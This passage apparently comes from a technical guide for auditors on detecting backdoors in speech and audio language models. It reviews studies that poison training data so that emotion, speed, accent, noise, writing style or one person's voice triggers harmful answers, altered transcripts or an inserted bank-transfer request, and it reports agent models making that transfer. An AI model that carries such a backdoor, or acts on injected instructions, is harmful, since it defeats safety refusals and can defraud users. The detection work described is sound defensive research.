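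The most effective emotional trigger also changed with the data. In English it was usually sadness, and in Chinese it was usually neutral speech, while in RAVDESS sadness was among the least effective. A neutral trigger would be nearly useless to a real attacker, because it would activate on most ordinary calls. But its success shows that a classifier can learn a consistent manner of speaking as a trigger even when it carries no strong feeling. An auditor who tests only anger or the most dramatic emotions could miss a trigger that uses sadness.

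These success rates are higher than an attacker could expect in practice because of how the training data was prepared. Schoof and colleagues removed the target's own recordings in the trigger emotion and relabeled everyone else's. If sadness was the trigger, the network was never trained on a correctly labeled sad recording from any of the other speakers. A company's own training data would normally contain many such recordings, which would weaken the backdoor.

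*EmoAttack* (2024) instead used emotional voice conversion, which changes the emotion of a recording but keeps its words and timbre. The attack worked in two classification tasks, and intense emotions worked better. This is hard to reconcile with EmoBack, where neutral and sad speech did so well. Differences in the tasks and networks could explain the conflict. Or software may have to alter a recording more to make it sound intensely emotional, which leaves stronger traces that a classifier can learn.

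Later attacks put several vocal triggers into one model. Yao and colleagues transcribed clips and had a speech language model read the transcripts aloud in a chosen voice or emotion. They planted three triggers (a female voice, a male voice and anger) or five (those plus sadness and happiness) in classifiers for command words and speakers. When they added triggers without further changes to training, each trigger needed about 250 to 350 poisoned clips. An algorithm that balances the ordinary task against the backdoors during training reduced this to 90 to 130. An attacker who only supplies data couldn't use this algorithm, because it changes how the model trains. *Pmeta-TLA* also aims for several backdoors at once, using timbre.

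Yao and colleagues also compared earlier attacks. Those that changed the voice needed 200 to 300 poisoned clips per trigger, while those that added noise or sounds needed 300 to 500 and lowered clean accuracy more. The smaller number of clips makes vocal triggers worth testing for, but these classifiers were trained from scratch to choose among a few labels, so they are very different from an audio language model that already has safety training and answers in sentences.

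### Five triggers in three audio language models

Lin and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They built a benchmark, AudioSafe, with 2,000 items in nine areas such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They put a trigger into 5% of the AudioSafe training data, which is at most 100 recordings, and added 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations to keep the models useful. They did this with five triggers, using Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o.

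Three of the triggers transform the speech. The speed trigger stretches or compresses the recording in time, the volume trigger multiplies the waveform by a constant, and the accent trigger changes pronunciation and prosody. The other two are emotion and background noise. These are the trigger success rates on AudioSafe:

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
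| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 51.1% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Speed and emotion look like perfect triggers here, but the training made the rule easy to learn. If the clean harmful requests were all spoken in an ordinary way, as the design implies, the model was always trained to answer harmful requests in fast or emotional speech and refuse the rest. Safety data that includes refusals of fast and angry requests would give the model evidence against that rule. Nobody has measured how many such examples it would take to weaken the trigger.

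Lin and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate. Success rose fastest for emotion, which worked more than 90% of the time in every model at a rate of 3%, or at most 60 recordings. The paper's introduction reports more than 95% for both emotion and speed at that rate. For speed and noise, the amount of poisoning needed depended on the model. MiniCPM-o reached 85.6% at a rate of 2%, while the two Qwen models needed more poisoned data to reach that level.

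The accent trigger's success rate rose slowly and almost linearly as more of the training data was poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, it reached 79.8% in MiniCPM-o and between 38% and 43% in the Qwen models. These figures are a few points higher than some of those in the table, which suggests that accent results vary a little between training runs. Because the success rate had not leveled off, an attacker might get a better accent trigger by poisoning more data. Poisoning more data did not help the volume trigger, whose success rate never rose above 6.2%.

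### How much of the compliance comes from the trigger

A trigger's success rate is informative only when compared with the model's behavior without the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers 53% of harmful requests spoken in the trigger accent. The trigger has a large effect if the model answers almost none in an ordinary accent, but hardly any effect if it answers 45%.

Let s be the share of triggered requests that the model answers and r the share of clean requests that it refuses. The share of clean requests that it doesn't refuse is 1 − r, so the trigger adds

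D = s − (1 − r)

For accent on AdvBench, Lin and colleagues report s = 53.0% and r = 54.7%. The model therefore failed to refuse 45.3% of requests without the trigger, and D is 53.0 − 45.3 = 7.7 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for accent and volume on all four benchmarks, using averages over the three models. AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench are collections of harmful requests that other researchers had published. Lin and colleagues used them to test whether the backdoors carry over to new requests.

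| Trigger | Benchmark | Clean requests refused | Clean requests not refused | Triggered requests answered | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | AudioSafe | 98.9% | 1.1% | 51.1% | +50.0 |
| Accent | AdvBench | 54.7% | 45.3% | 53.0% | +7.7 |
| Accent | MaliciousInstruct | 80.7% | 19.3% | 8.0% | −11.3 |
| Accent | JailbreakBench | 55.0% | 45.0% | 52.0% | +7.0 |
| Volume | AudioSafe | 89.6% | 10.4% | 4.9% | −5.5 |
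| Volume | AdvBench | 70.3% | 29.7% | 6.7% | −23.0 |
| Volume | MaliciousInstruct | 70.7% | 29.3% | 0.0% | −29.3 |
| Volume | JailbreakBench | 84.2% | 15.8% | 4.3% | −11.5 |

The other three triggers work well on all four benchmarks, with differences of 95 to 100 points for speed, 91 to 99 for emotion and 88 to 98 for noise.

The accent trigger, by contrast, barely works outside the benchmark that supplied its training data. MiniCPM-o is the clearest example, with a difference of 78.2 points on AudioSafe and 9.0 on AdvBench. The average difference of 7 points on JailbreakBench could be due to chance. That benchmark has 100 harmful requests, and if each model received all of them in both versions and the results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 15 points.

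The negative differences for volume are more likely to come from a mismatch between the two measures than from the models refusing more often when the volume changed. Lin and colleagues score clean requests by whether the model refused and triggered requests by whether it gave a harmful response. A confused or irrelevant reply therefore counts as "not refused" for a clean request but does not count as "answered" for a triggered one, so the calculation can understate what a trigger adds. For accent on AdvBench, the true effect is more than 7.7 points if some of the 45.3% were harmless rambling. To settle this, a study would have to report refusals and harmful answers separately for both versions of each request.

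Feng and colleagues found that an untampered Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to only 1.54% of AdvBench requests in a neutral voice. After training with the accent trigger, the same type of model failed to refuse 45% of clean AdvBench requests. Even if many of those replies were harmless, an ordinary AdvBench safety test without accents would have raised an alarm. The model still refused 99.8% of clean AudioSafe requests, so a test on that dataset would not have revealed the problem.

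An auditor should therefore start with harmful requests in an ordinary voice, taken from several datasets that the model's developer probably didn't train on. If the model does badly on them, something is wrong with it, but the auditor can't tell from this test whether the cause is a failed backdoor or careless fine-tuning.

It is unclear why the accent trigger also affected clean requests. On AdvBench, all three models failed to refuse between 44 and 47% of clean requests, even though the trigger had worked very differently in each model on AudioSafe. The similar rates suggest that the cause is in the recordings rather than in any one model. Perhaps the voice that read the clean AdvBench requests resembled the trigger accent, so the models could hardly distinguish the two versions.

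### Why volume fails

Lin and colleagues conclude that audio language models are naturally robust to changes in volume. Another possible reason is that the change never reached the model. Many audio pipelines normalize each recording, which means they rescale it to a standard range before the model processes it. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, for example, applied min-max normalization to every clip:

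x′ = (x − min x)/(max x − min x)

Multiplying the recording by a positive constant α multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by α, which cancels out. The loud and quiet versions become numerically identical, so a model can't learn to distinguish them, however much poisoned data it is trained on. Dividing each clip by its own peak has the same effect. Rescaling a whole dataset by one shared number does not, because it preserves the relative differences in volume between clips.

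Lin and colleagues don't report whether they normalized the audio, so their result can't separate a model that ignores volume from a pipeline that removes it. There is some evidence that loudness can get through. Billa found it still partly readable in Ultravox's last layers. Many encoders also begin by converting the waveform into a logarithmic spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. On that grid, multiplying the waveform by α adds the same constant, 2 log α, to every cell:

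log |αS|² = log |S|² + 2 log α

The volume then remains as a simple shift unless a later step removes it. An encoder could detect this shift, but one trained on recordings from near and distant microphones would probably learn to ignore it, because volume does little to identify the words spoken. That would make the encoder truly robust to changes in volume, though further training might undo this. An attacker who altered the encoder directly would have a better chance of undoing it than one who only supplied data.

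The low refusal rate on clean requests fits either explanation. If a model can't distinguish the poisoned recordings from ordinary ones, 5% of the harmful requests in its training data are paired with an answer and 95% with a refusal, with no pattern it could learn. Training on such contradictory examples can weaken refusals in general. Losing volume information before the first layer would probably have the same effect.

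An auditor can check whether an open model's preprocessing removes volume differences in minutes, by processing one recording at several volumes and comparing the resulting numbers. If they match, a pure change in volume can't be a trigger in that product, and the auditor can skip it. Otherwise, volume needs at least a short test. Every version of the recording has to be quiet enough to avoid clipping, where the loudest peaks exceed the permitted range and get cut off, because normalization doesn't remove the distortion this causes.

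Shouting changes a voice's pitch, timing and balance of high and low frequencies, none of which change when a recording is simply rescaled to be louder. The failure of Lin and colleagues' volume trigger is therefore not evidence that shouting would fail as a trigger. An auditor should test shouted and soft speech along with emotion, using recordings of people actually speaking that way.

### Emotion and accent, or traces of the software

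A backdoor trained on synthetic anger may not respond to real anger if the model learned some trace of the synthesizer instead of the emotion. The same could happen with a synthetic accent. An auditor who used a different synthesizer might then miss the backdoor too.

Of the published attacks, EmoBack is the least open to this doubt, because its emotional recordings came from people. The speaker-activated backdoors of Krčo and colleagues don't depend on synthesis either.

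The multi-trigger attack by Yao and colleagues is much more open to this confound, because all the poisoned clips came from a speech language model while the clean clips were real recordings. In the paper's formulas, every trigger leads to the same false label, so a classifier could have reached a high success rate just by separating synthetic speech from real speech. The researchers had ten listeners rate how natural the clips sounded and used another audio model to check for the intended emotion or voice. Those checks show that the feature was present in the clips, but not that the classifier used it.

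Whether Lin and colleagues' models learned the intended vocal feature probably depends on the trigger. AdvBench and similar collections consist of written requests, so the clean versions were presumably synthetic too, in which case synthetic speech alone couldn't have been the trigger. But Lin and colleagues don't describe how they made the emotional or accented recordings. If the accented requests needed a different synthetic voice, the models may have learned that voice instead of the accent. Roh and colleagues' accent results for untampered models raise a similar doubt.

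A more basic doubt about emotion is whether the trigger was in the speech itself. Lin and colleagues' formula adds a separate low-amplitude signal to an unchanged recording. Taken literally, that could mean mixing in a laugh or a sob, and the 100% success rate would then measure the effect of an added sound. However, a filter that keeps only the speech nearly eliminated the noise trigger, while the emotion trigger still worked 76% of the time on average. Most of the emotion signal therefore seems to have been in the speech, or at least in sound that the filter accepted as speech.

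A speed trigger that works on processed recordings may not work when someone actually talks fast. To change the speed without changing the pitch, the software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and puts them back together with different spacing, which can leave a faint roughness that naturally fast speech doesn't have. The software also compresses every sound equally, whereas people who talk fast shorten some sounds more than others and drop some altogether.

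An auditor who finds a suspicious reaction can separate the feature from its traces with a control recording that went through the same software but lacks the feature:

- For speed, speed up the recording and then slow it down by the same factor. It keeps traces from both steps but plays at its normal rate.
- For emotion, have the conversion software turn neutral speech into neutral speech.
- For accent, have the same synthetic voice read the request in a standard accent, if the system allows it.

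Suppose a model answers 2% of the original requests, 4% of the control recordings and 90% of the angry ones. The software then accounts for about 2 percentage points of the increase and the anger for 86. If the model instead answers 85% of the control recordings, the software accounts for 83 points and the anger for only 5.

Either result would reveal a backdoor if an untampered copy of the model doesn't react the same way, but real anger would probably activate only the first. To confirm that real anger does activate it, people should record some of the requests themselves, as three speakers did for Qian and Li's panic test.

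### Which features to test first

The triggers that succeeded in audio language models had very large effects, so an auditor needs few requests for each version of the voice. If the auditor tests 20 harmful requests that the model refuses in an ordinary voice, a trigger that works 90% of the time would produce about 18 answers. Even in an angry voice, the untampered MiniCPM-o-2.6 would answer only one or two, based on the 8% rate that Feng and colleagues measured. Most of the audit's effort should therefore go into covering more emotions, speeds and accents rather than more requests for each.

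Speed is the first feature to test because it had the most consistent effect across the four benchmarks, and an auditor can produce the test recordings from existing ones in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues' formula allows the trigger to be faster or slower than normal, and nobody has shown that a trigger trained at one speed also works at another. The test should therefore cover several faster and slower speeds. The same batch can include pitch, since software can shift it just as easily and attackers have already used it against classifiers.

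Emotion comes second in the schedule but warrants the largest share of the testing. Emotional triggers worked at the lowest poisoning rates, succeeded with human recordings in EmoBack, and can occur in a real call without an attacker's help. Emotion also takes the most work to cover. The most effective emotion varied by dataset, so tests with anger can't replace tests with sadness or happiness. Feng and colleagues found that only high-intensity anger had much effect on MiniCPM-o-2.6, which is a reason to include strong versions as well as mild ones.

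Accent comes third. Its 50-point effect on AudioSafe is too large to ignore, particularly for a model similar to MiniCPM-o, but it almost disappeared on other requests. An accent trigger that works a third of the time, as it did in Qwen2-Audio, would produce about seven answers out of 20, which is still easy to notice. Choosing accents is harder than choosing emotions because there are far more of them. It is sensible to start with the accents of the product's users, each in at least two voices. Accent should move up the list if the model's training data came from a source that could have singled out one group of speakers.

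Volume is the last feature to test, and it needs no test if preprocessing removes differences in volume. Otherwise, one quiet and one loud version of the same 20 requests are enough for a first check, because no published result justifies a larger one.

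## Testing whether one person's voice changes the output

A model can pass every test of speed, emotion, accent and volume and still have a backdoor triggered by one person's voice, because the test recordings contain the trigger only if that person speaks in some of them. The October 2026 study by Krčo and colleagues shows how well such backdoors work on that person's ordinary speech.

### How reliably the voice worked as a trigger

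For their main target, Judi Dench, the researchers used two minutes of her real speech from VoxCeleb2, a corpus of celebrity recordings, and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning system. They trained each model to replace anything she said with "I am hacked" and to transcribe everyone else normally. They tested it on 190 real clips from 20 recording sessions kept out of training. The results for Dench are averages over three training runs.

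| Model | Success, Judi Dench | False activations, other VoxCeleb2 speakers | Average success, four other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (a recognizer from Nvidia) | 97.0% | 0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The paper's text gives 83.5% for Whisper-medium in one place, but its tables consistently give 90.2%. The runs also varied a lot. Whisper-medium's standard deviation across three runs is 14.3 points, and since no run can exceed 100%, the worst must have been about 74%.

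The other four targets were the actors Dev Patel, Naomi Watts, Ryan Gosling and Michael Sheen. In Whisper-medium, their voices worked as triggers 49.9%, 53.2%, 61.5% and 67.7% of the time, averaged over three runs. Another table, which compares eight models, has slightly different figures for the same people, from 48.5% to 70.6%. The drop from Dench to the others is largest in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, where no other voice worked more than 43.1% of the time. The four voices worked most often in Whisper-large, averaging 86.8%. Five speakers from one corpus are too few to show what makes a voice a good trigger.

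An attacker needs only a couple of minutes of the target's speech, so anyone who has given a short public interview is a possible target. With two minutes of real speech and no cloned speech, the Dench trigger worked 72.6% of the time in Whisper-medium. Adding cloned speech raised this to 90.2%, and using six minutes of real speech instead of two raised it only slightly further, to 91.2%.

People who sound like the target can also activate the backdoor. For each target, Krčo and colleagues took 20 clips from each of the 16 speakers whose voices a speaker-recognition model rated closest to the target's. Whisper-medium's Naomi Watts backdoor activated on 10.9% of these clips, which came from 10 of the 16 speakers. The Judi Dench backdoor activated on 2.8% of clips in Whisper-medium and 7.2% in Whisper-large. A few people can account for most of the false activations. In Whisper-large, all 22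 false activations among speakers who shared the target's accent came from two people. The similarity score alone didn't predict which speakers would cause the most false activations.

Background noise lowered the backdoor's average success rate in Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and moderate reverberation lowered it to 83.5%. Restricting the audio to telephone bandwidth lowered it to 53.2%, but with a standard deviation of 49.0 points. Three runs can have that average and standard deviation only if one success rate was close to 100%, one was around 60% and one was at or near zero. So the telephone filter disabled the backdoor in one run and left it practically intact in another. A company that receives speech only by phone therefore can't rely on the reduced bandwidth to disable a backdoor, and an auditor who tests only over the phone could miss one that works in the mobile app.

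### Why a recognizer can act on a voice it learned to ignore

Training on thousands of voices teaches a recognizer to write the same words whoever says them. This training doesn't reward the model for using the speaker's identity, but it doesn't require the model to discard that information.

The probes in *Beyond Decodability* still found traces of the speaker in a recognizer's top layers. To measure how much those traces matter, the paper reconstructs the model's internal state from known features, such as the speech sounds and the speaker, then leaves one feature out to see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Leaving out the speaker made very little difference in the recognizer's top layers. But identity accounted for nearly everything in the top layers of a copy tuned to identify speakers, which shows that further training can make a faint signal dominant.

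The attack on Whisper-medium works in a similar way. Krčo and colleagues first trained the model to tell speakers apart while it continued to transcribe, then trained it to produce the false output for one voice. For comparison, they trained a second model on the false output alone for the same total time. In the last encoder layer of both models, a probe could separate the target speaker from others with about 98% accuracy. They take this as evidence that ordinary recognizer training doesn't remove speaker identity. The evidence is weak because both models had already learned to react to the target, but the results for untampered models in *Beyond Decodability* support the same conclusion.

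The target's identity was more prominent in the two-stage backdoored model than in the one-stage model. Whether the speaker was the target explained 72% of the variation along the main direction in which the encoder's internal states differed in the two-stage model, but less than 1% in the one-stage model.

To find out whether the backdoor used this information, the researchers copied internal states from one model into the other (activation patching). They chose 16 clips of the target on which the two-stage model produced "I am hacked" and the one-stage model did not. Copying a single late encoder layer from the two-stage model into the one-stage model made the one-stage model produce the phrase on 12 of the 16. Copying in the opposite direction, from layer 7 onward, removed the backdoor from the two-stage model. The late encoder layers therefore carried the signal that triggered the backdoor.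 Sixteen clips is a small sample (the 95% interval for 12 out of 16 is about 48 to 93%). The one-stage model also already had its own backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show that patching would work in a model without one.

These findings don't give an auditor a simple internal test for a voice trigger. Clean recognizers also encode some speaker identity, so detecting it with a probe is little evidence of a trigger. Looking for a dominant identity signal would have missed the one-stage model, whose trigger worked 84.9% of the time.

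Asking an audio language model who is speaking is also an unreliable way to check for a voice trigger. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked six such models whether two clips came from the same person. The models' equal error rates, measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent, ranged from about 22% to 48%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an error rate of 45% on pairs of speakers of the same gender. Yet the Dench backdoor worked 92.4% of the time in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B.

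### A replaced transcript, a reversed meaning and an added instruction

"I am hacked" is a convenient output for researchers, but any user would notice it. Krčo and colleagues also tried to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a "not". This worked on 35.0% of Dench's clips where such an edit was possible, and the attack falsely activated on 1.6% of other people's clips. The untampered model scored 3.4% on Dench's clips by the same measure, because the reference transcripts came from another recognizer and contained errors.

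Reversing the meaning is harder to learn because each sentence needs a different false output. Without the first training stage, the success rate fell to 12.6%. According to the text, false activations stayed at 1.6%, but the table gives 4.0%.

The third version kept Dench's words and added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. Whisper-medium inserted the request into 93.2% of her transcripts and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B into 77.4%. The researchers then gave up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each run to an AI agent with access to a simulated bank. This is how often the agent made the transfer:

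| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The abstract's figures of 96.9% for insertion and "up to 87.5%" for transfers both differ from the detailed results above. The transfer rates count only transcripts that already contained the request. Multiplying the insertion and transfer rates shows that roughly 77% of everything Dench said led to a transfer with Whisper-medium and Opus, and about 45% with Whisper-medium and Haiku.

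The agent has no sign that anything is wrong, because its user appears to have asked for a transfer. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer agents may be more cautious, so an auditor should test the agent that the product uses. Asking the user to confirm on a screen would help, but spoken confirmation might not, because the answer would go through the same recognizer.

How often the backdoor must work depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants money needs it to work once, so a voice that triggers it only occasionally is still a risk. An attacker who wants to distort someone's record gains a little from each altered sentence, so the backdoor has to work often.

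### What gives the backdoor away

The Dench backdoors that replaced the transcript had very different side effects in different models.

| Model | False activations on FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS | Word error rate on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 0% | 6.69% → 13.24% | 3.46% → 4.15% |
| Parakeet | 0% | 9.2% → 10.29% | 2.4% → 3.05% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 26.12% | 5.87% → 30.92% | 3.54% → 3.88% |
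| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.46% | 9.90% → 26.32% | 5.75% → 1.87% |

The two Qwen models would be easy to catch on FLEURS, where they wrote "I am hacked" for about a fifth to a quarter of clips from people who weren't the target. These false activations explain nearly all of the rise in word error rate. An "I am hacked" transcript gets almost every word wrong, so activations on 26.12% of clips would by themselves raise the smaller model's error rate from 5.87% to about 30%. But an auditor who relied on LibriSpeech, which the attackers had used in training, would have seen the larger model improve.

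Whisper-medium never produced the attacker's phrase on FLEURS, so its extra errors there could be mistaken for the result of careless fine-tuning. The version that reversed meanings raised the FLEURS error rate more, from 6.7% to 19.7%. Parakeet showed almost no sign of the attack, as its error rate rose by at most 1.57 points on any of three benchmarks.

Future attacks of this kind may avoid higher error rates. In face recognition, *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes altered networks that failed to match two photos of a chosen celebrity at least 97% of the time, while their accuracy on other people mostly fell by less than 0.05%. Testing the voices of the people most at risk is therefore worthwhile even when a speech model has good benchmark scores.

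### Whose voice to test, and what to record

A test of randomly chosen voices would almost never include the target, so the auditor has to start with a list of specific people. Krčo and colleagues suggest chief executives, politicians and journalists. Fraud with cloned voices suggests similar people, because it shows whose voices criminals choose to imitate. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reports an FBI warning about the US midterm elections, and WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports charges against three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives. Neither case involved a backdoor. Within a company, the list should include anyone who can approve payments or change access rights by voice.

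The person has to consent, partly because anyone who obtained the recordings could clone their voice. It is also sensible not to tell the model's supplier whose voice is being tested.

One long recording of a person isn't enough to test whether their voice changes the output. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a person's voice changes with emotion, fatigue, illness, speaking style and age, and that the microphone and channel change the recording further. Eight short sessions on different days are therefore more useful than one session of the same total length. Some sessions should use a good microphone and others the product's normal channel, including the telephone if customers use it. Any voice anonymization applied before the audio reaches the model should be off for at least part of the test, because it can suppress the trigger.

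Cloned speech is a poor substitute for real recordings, though it would be cheaper. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) cloned the speakers of 507 Turkish recordings and tested how informative the clones were about recognizers' error rates on real speech. The best set was only as informative as 70 to 122 real recordings, depending on which recognizers they used. Two real recordings of the same person had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.55 to 0.65 between clones from three systems and the person they imitated. The encoder in Krčo and colleagues' two-stage model also placed real and cloned speech from Dench in separate clusters. If a clone triggers the attacker's output, that is a real finding, but the person's own voice might trigger it even when a clone doesn't.

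The script should use things people say to the product, including requests it can act on, with plenty of sentences both with and without "not". Someone then has to correct the script to match the recording. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a speaker reading 106 prepared messages departed from the script in 85 of them. An auditor who doesn't check could mistake a reader's slip for a "not" inserted by the hidden behavior.

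### Matched speakers and an independent recognizer

An unusual accent or a quiet voice can raise the error rate without any backdoor, so other people need to read the same script. They should share the target's gender, accent and approximate age, and speak at a similar volume. A dedicated speaker-recognition model can help find similar voices. ECAPA-TDNN, which Thebaud and colleagues used for comparison, had an equal error rate of 0.96% on a list of same-gender pairs. A few speakers who sound nothing like the target should also read the script, because very similar voices can set off the same backdoor and hide the difference between the target and the other speakers.

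The second comparison is between recognizers. An untampered copy of the model is the best choice, but if the auditor doesn't have one, an independent recognizer can transcribe the same clips. Software engineers call this differential testing, which means giving several programs the same input and looking for different outputs. *CrossASR++* (2021) does this for speech recognition.

The second recognizer should come from another developer and share no components or training transcripts with the first. Finding one can be difficult because some speech models build on others. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on Whisper's transcripts, and *Beyond Transcription* (2025) notes that Qwen2-Audio reuses the encoder of Whisper-large-v3. If a shared encoder contained a backdoor, both recognizers might make the same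 false change, and comparing their outputs would then not reveal it.

Recognizers often disagree, which does not by itself prove there is a backdoor. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom Scribe left words out. Settings can also affect the error rate. A speech detector that discarded apparent silence raised one Whisper system's error rate on whispers from 10.1% to 51.4%. If the suspected target speaks softly, such errors alone could look like the effect of a backdoor.

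An invented sentence doesn't prove tampering either. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* cites a test of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, in which about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases nobody spoke. Whisper invented phrases more often for people who paused longer, and 38% of the invented phrases had harmful content.

### Counting the differences

Word error rate is too blunt for this test. If a backdoor reverses the meaning of 27 out of 80 sentences by changing one word in each, and the sentences average 15 words, the error rate rises by only 27/1,200, or 2.25 points. It is better to count changes of meaning: an added or missing "not", a phrase nobody said, or an instruction nobody gave. Here is an invented result for a target who read 80 sentences and six matched speakers who read the same 80 each:

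| Speaker | Suspect recognizer | Independent recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Target (80 clips) | 27 changes (33.8%) | 1 change (1.3%) |
| Matched speakers (480 clips) | 9 changes (1.9%) | 7 changes (1.5%) |

The excess for the target is the gap between recognizers on the target's clips minus the gap on everyone else's:

(33.8 − 1.3) − (1.9 − 1.5) = 32.1 percentage points

Subtracting the second gap removes any general difference in quality between the two recognizers.

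The uncertainty is larger than it would be for 80 independent clips, because clips from one session share a microphone, a room and the speaker's mood. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, recommend estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole blocks of related clips at random and recalculating the difference each time. In one of their simulations, with blocks of 30 moderately correlated clips, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference 54.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for intervals from whole blocks. For this test, a block would be all the clips from one session for the target, and all the clips from one speaker for the matched group.

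The method works best with many blocks, and eight sessions and six matched speakers are few. A simple check is to compare the recognizers session by session. If each recognizer is equally likely to do worse each time, the suspect one has a 1 in 256 chance of doing worse on the target in all eight sessions. The matched speakers provide weaker evidence. Even with no backdoor, the target has a 1 in 7 chance of coming out worst among the seven people. Reducing that to 1 in 20 takes 19 matched speakers.

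The content of the model's output can identify the cause sooner than statistics can. An ordinary recognition error depends on how a particular sentence sounds. If the output includes the same unspoken request for one person's recordings from several days, but not when a matched speaker reads the same sentences, the person's voice is the most likely cause.

Eighty clips are usually enough to detect even a weak trigger. If a trigger works with probability p on each clip, and the clips are independent, the chance of at least one activation in n clips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 35% success rate of the reversed meanings, ten suitable clips give a 99% chance. Krčo and colleagues list 32 combinations for the four other targets, and the weakest was Michael Sheen's voice in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, at 3.8%. Eighty clips would detect that trigger about 95% of the time, though a single odd transcript would need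 follow-up recordings to confirm it.

If none of the 80 clips produces a suspicious change, the true rate of such changes for that person is probably below about 4%, at least for the kinds of sentence in the script. The result applies only to the version tested. Further clean training may remove a backdoor, and a compromised update can add one, so the recordings are worth keeping, with the person's permission, for testing each new version.

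## Testing for triggers in emotional wording and register

A caller can show anger through tone or word choice, but only the word choice appears in the transcript. In a cascaded system, angry wording can therefore activate a backdoor in the text model, while an angry voice with neutral words normally can't. Register, the kind of language people use in a particular setting, such as legal or casual language, can also be a trigger because word choice conveys it.

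### Angry voice, angry words, or both

| Case | Example | What the text model in a cascade receives | What an audio language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry voice, neutral words | Shouting "Please move my appointment to Friday" | Neutral text | Neutral words, angry sound |
| Neutral voice, angry words | Calmly saying "For God's sake, just move my damn appointment to Friday" | Angry text | Angry words, calm sound |
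| Angry voice, angry words | Shouting "For God's sake, just move my damn appointment to Friday" | Angry text | Angry words, angry sound |

A backdoor in an audio language model could respond to emotion in the voice, in the words, or only in both together. Real angry callers usually sound angry and use angry words, so a recording of one can't show what triggers the backdoor. To find out, an auditor needs four versions of the same request: angry words in a neutral voice, neutral words in an angry voice, both angry, and both neutral.

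Untampered models can react to wording too, as Qwen2-Audio did when Qian and Li gave it emotional wording in a flat voice.

### Sentence structure and style as triggers

Early text backdoors used a fixed keyword as the trigger, often a meaningless string such as "cf". Two studies in 2021 showed that a backdoor can work without a keyword. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause as the trigger. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." They poisoned 20% of the training data of BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, and the trigger worked 98.2 to 99.9% of the time on three tasks. They chose this structure because it was rare, making up 0.01% of the sentences in one training set. On the same data, a structure that made up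 32% of the sentences worked 88.9% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the rare one.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. In their main tests, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in three classifiers. More distinctive styles made better triggers. BERT could distinguish Bible-style sentences from the originals with 94.7% accuracy, and the Bible trigger worked 94.7% of the time. For tweets, the figures were 78.4% and 72.3%. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) points out that distinctive styles are also easier to spot as outliers, which is a drawback for the attacker.

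Some of these successes might have occurred without a backdoor. In a separate experiment in *Mind the Style of Text!*, the researchers restyled movie-review sentences up to 50 times each and, for 91 to 96% of them, found a version that an untampered classifier got wrong. Restyling can also change a sentence's meaning so that the "wrong" label is right, a possibility raised in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022). An auditor therefore has to give the restyled text to a clean model as well.

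More recent studies use models that write whole answers. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four models to add a link to a website whenever a request was in a chosen style. The training data consisted of general instructions, but the backdoors also worked on customer support tickets. An informal style triggered the link on 81.5 to 92.0% of the tickets, and a legal style on 88.0 to 97.5%.

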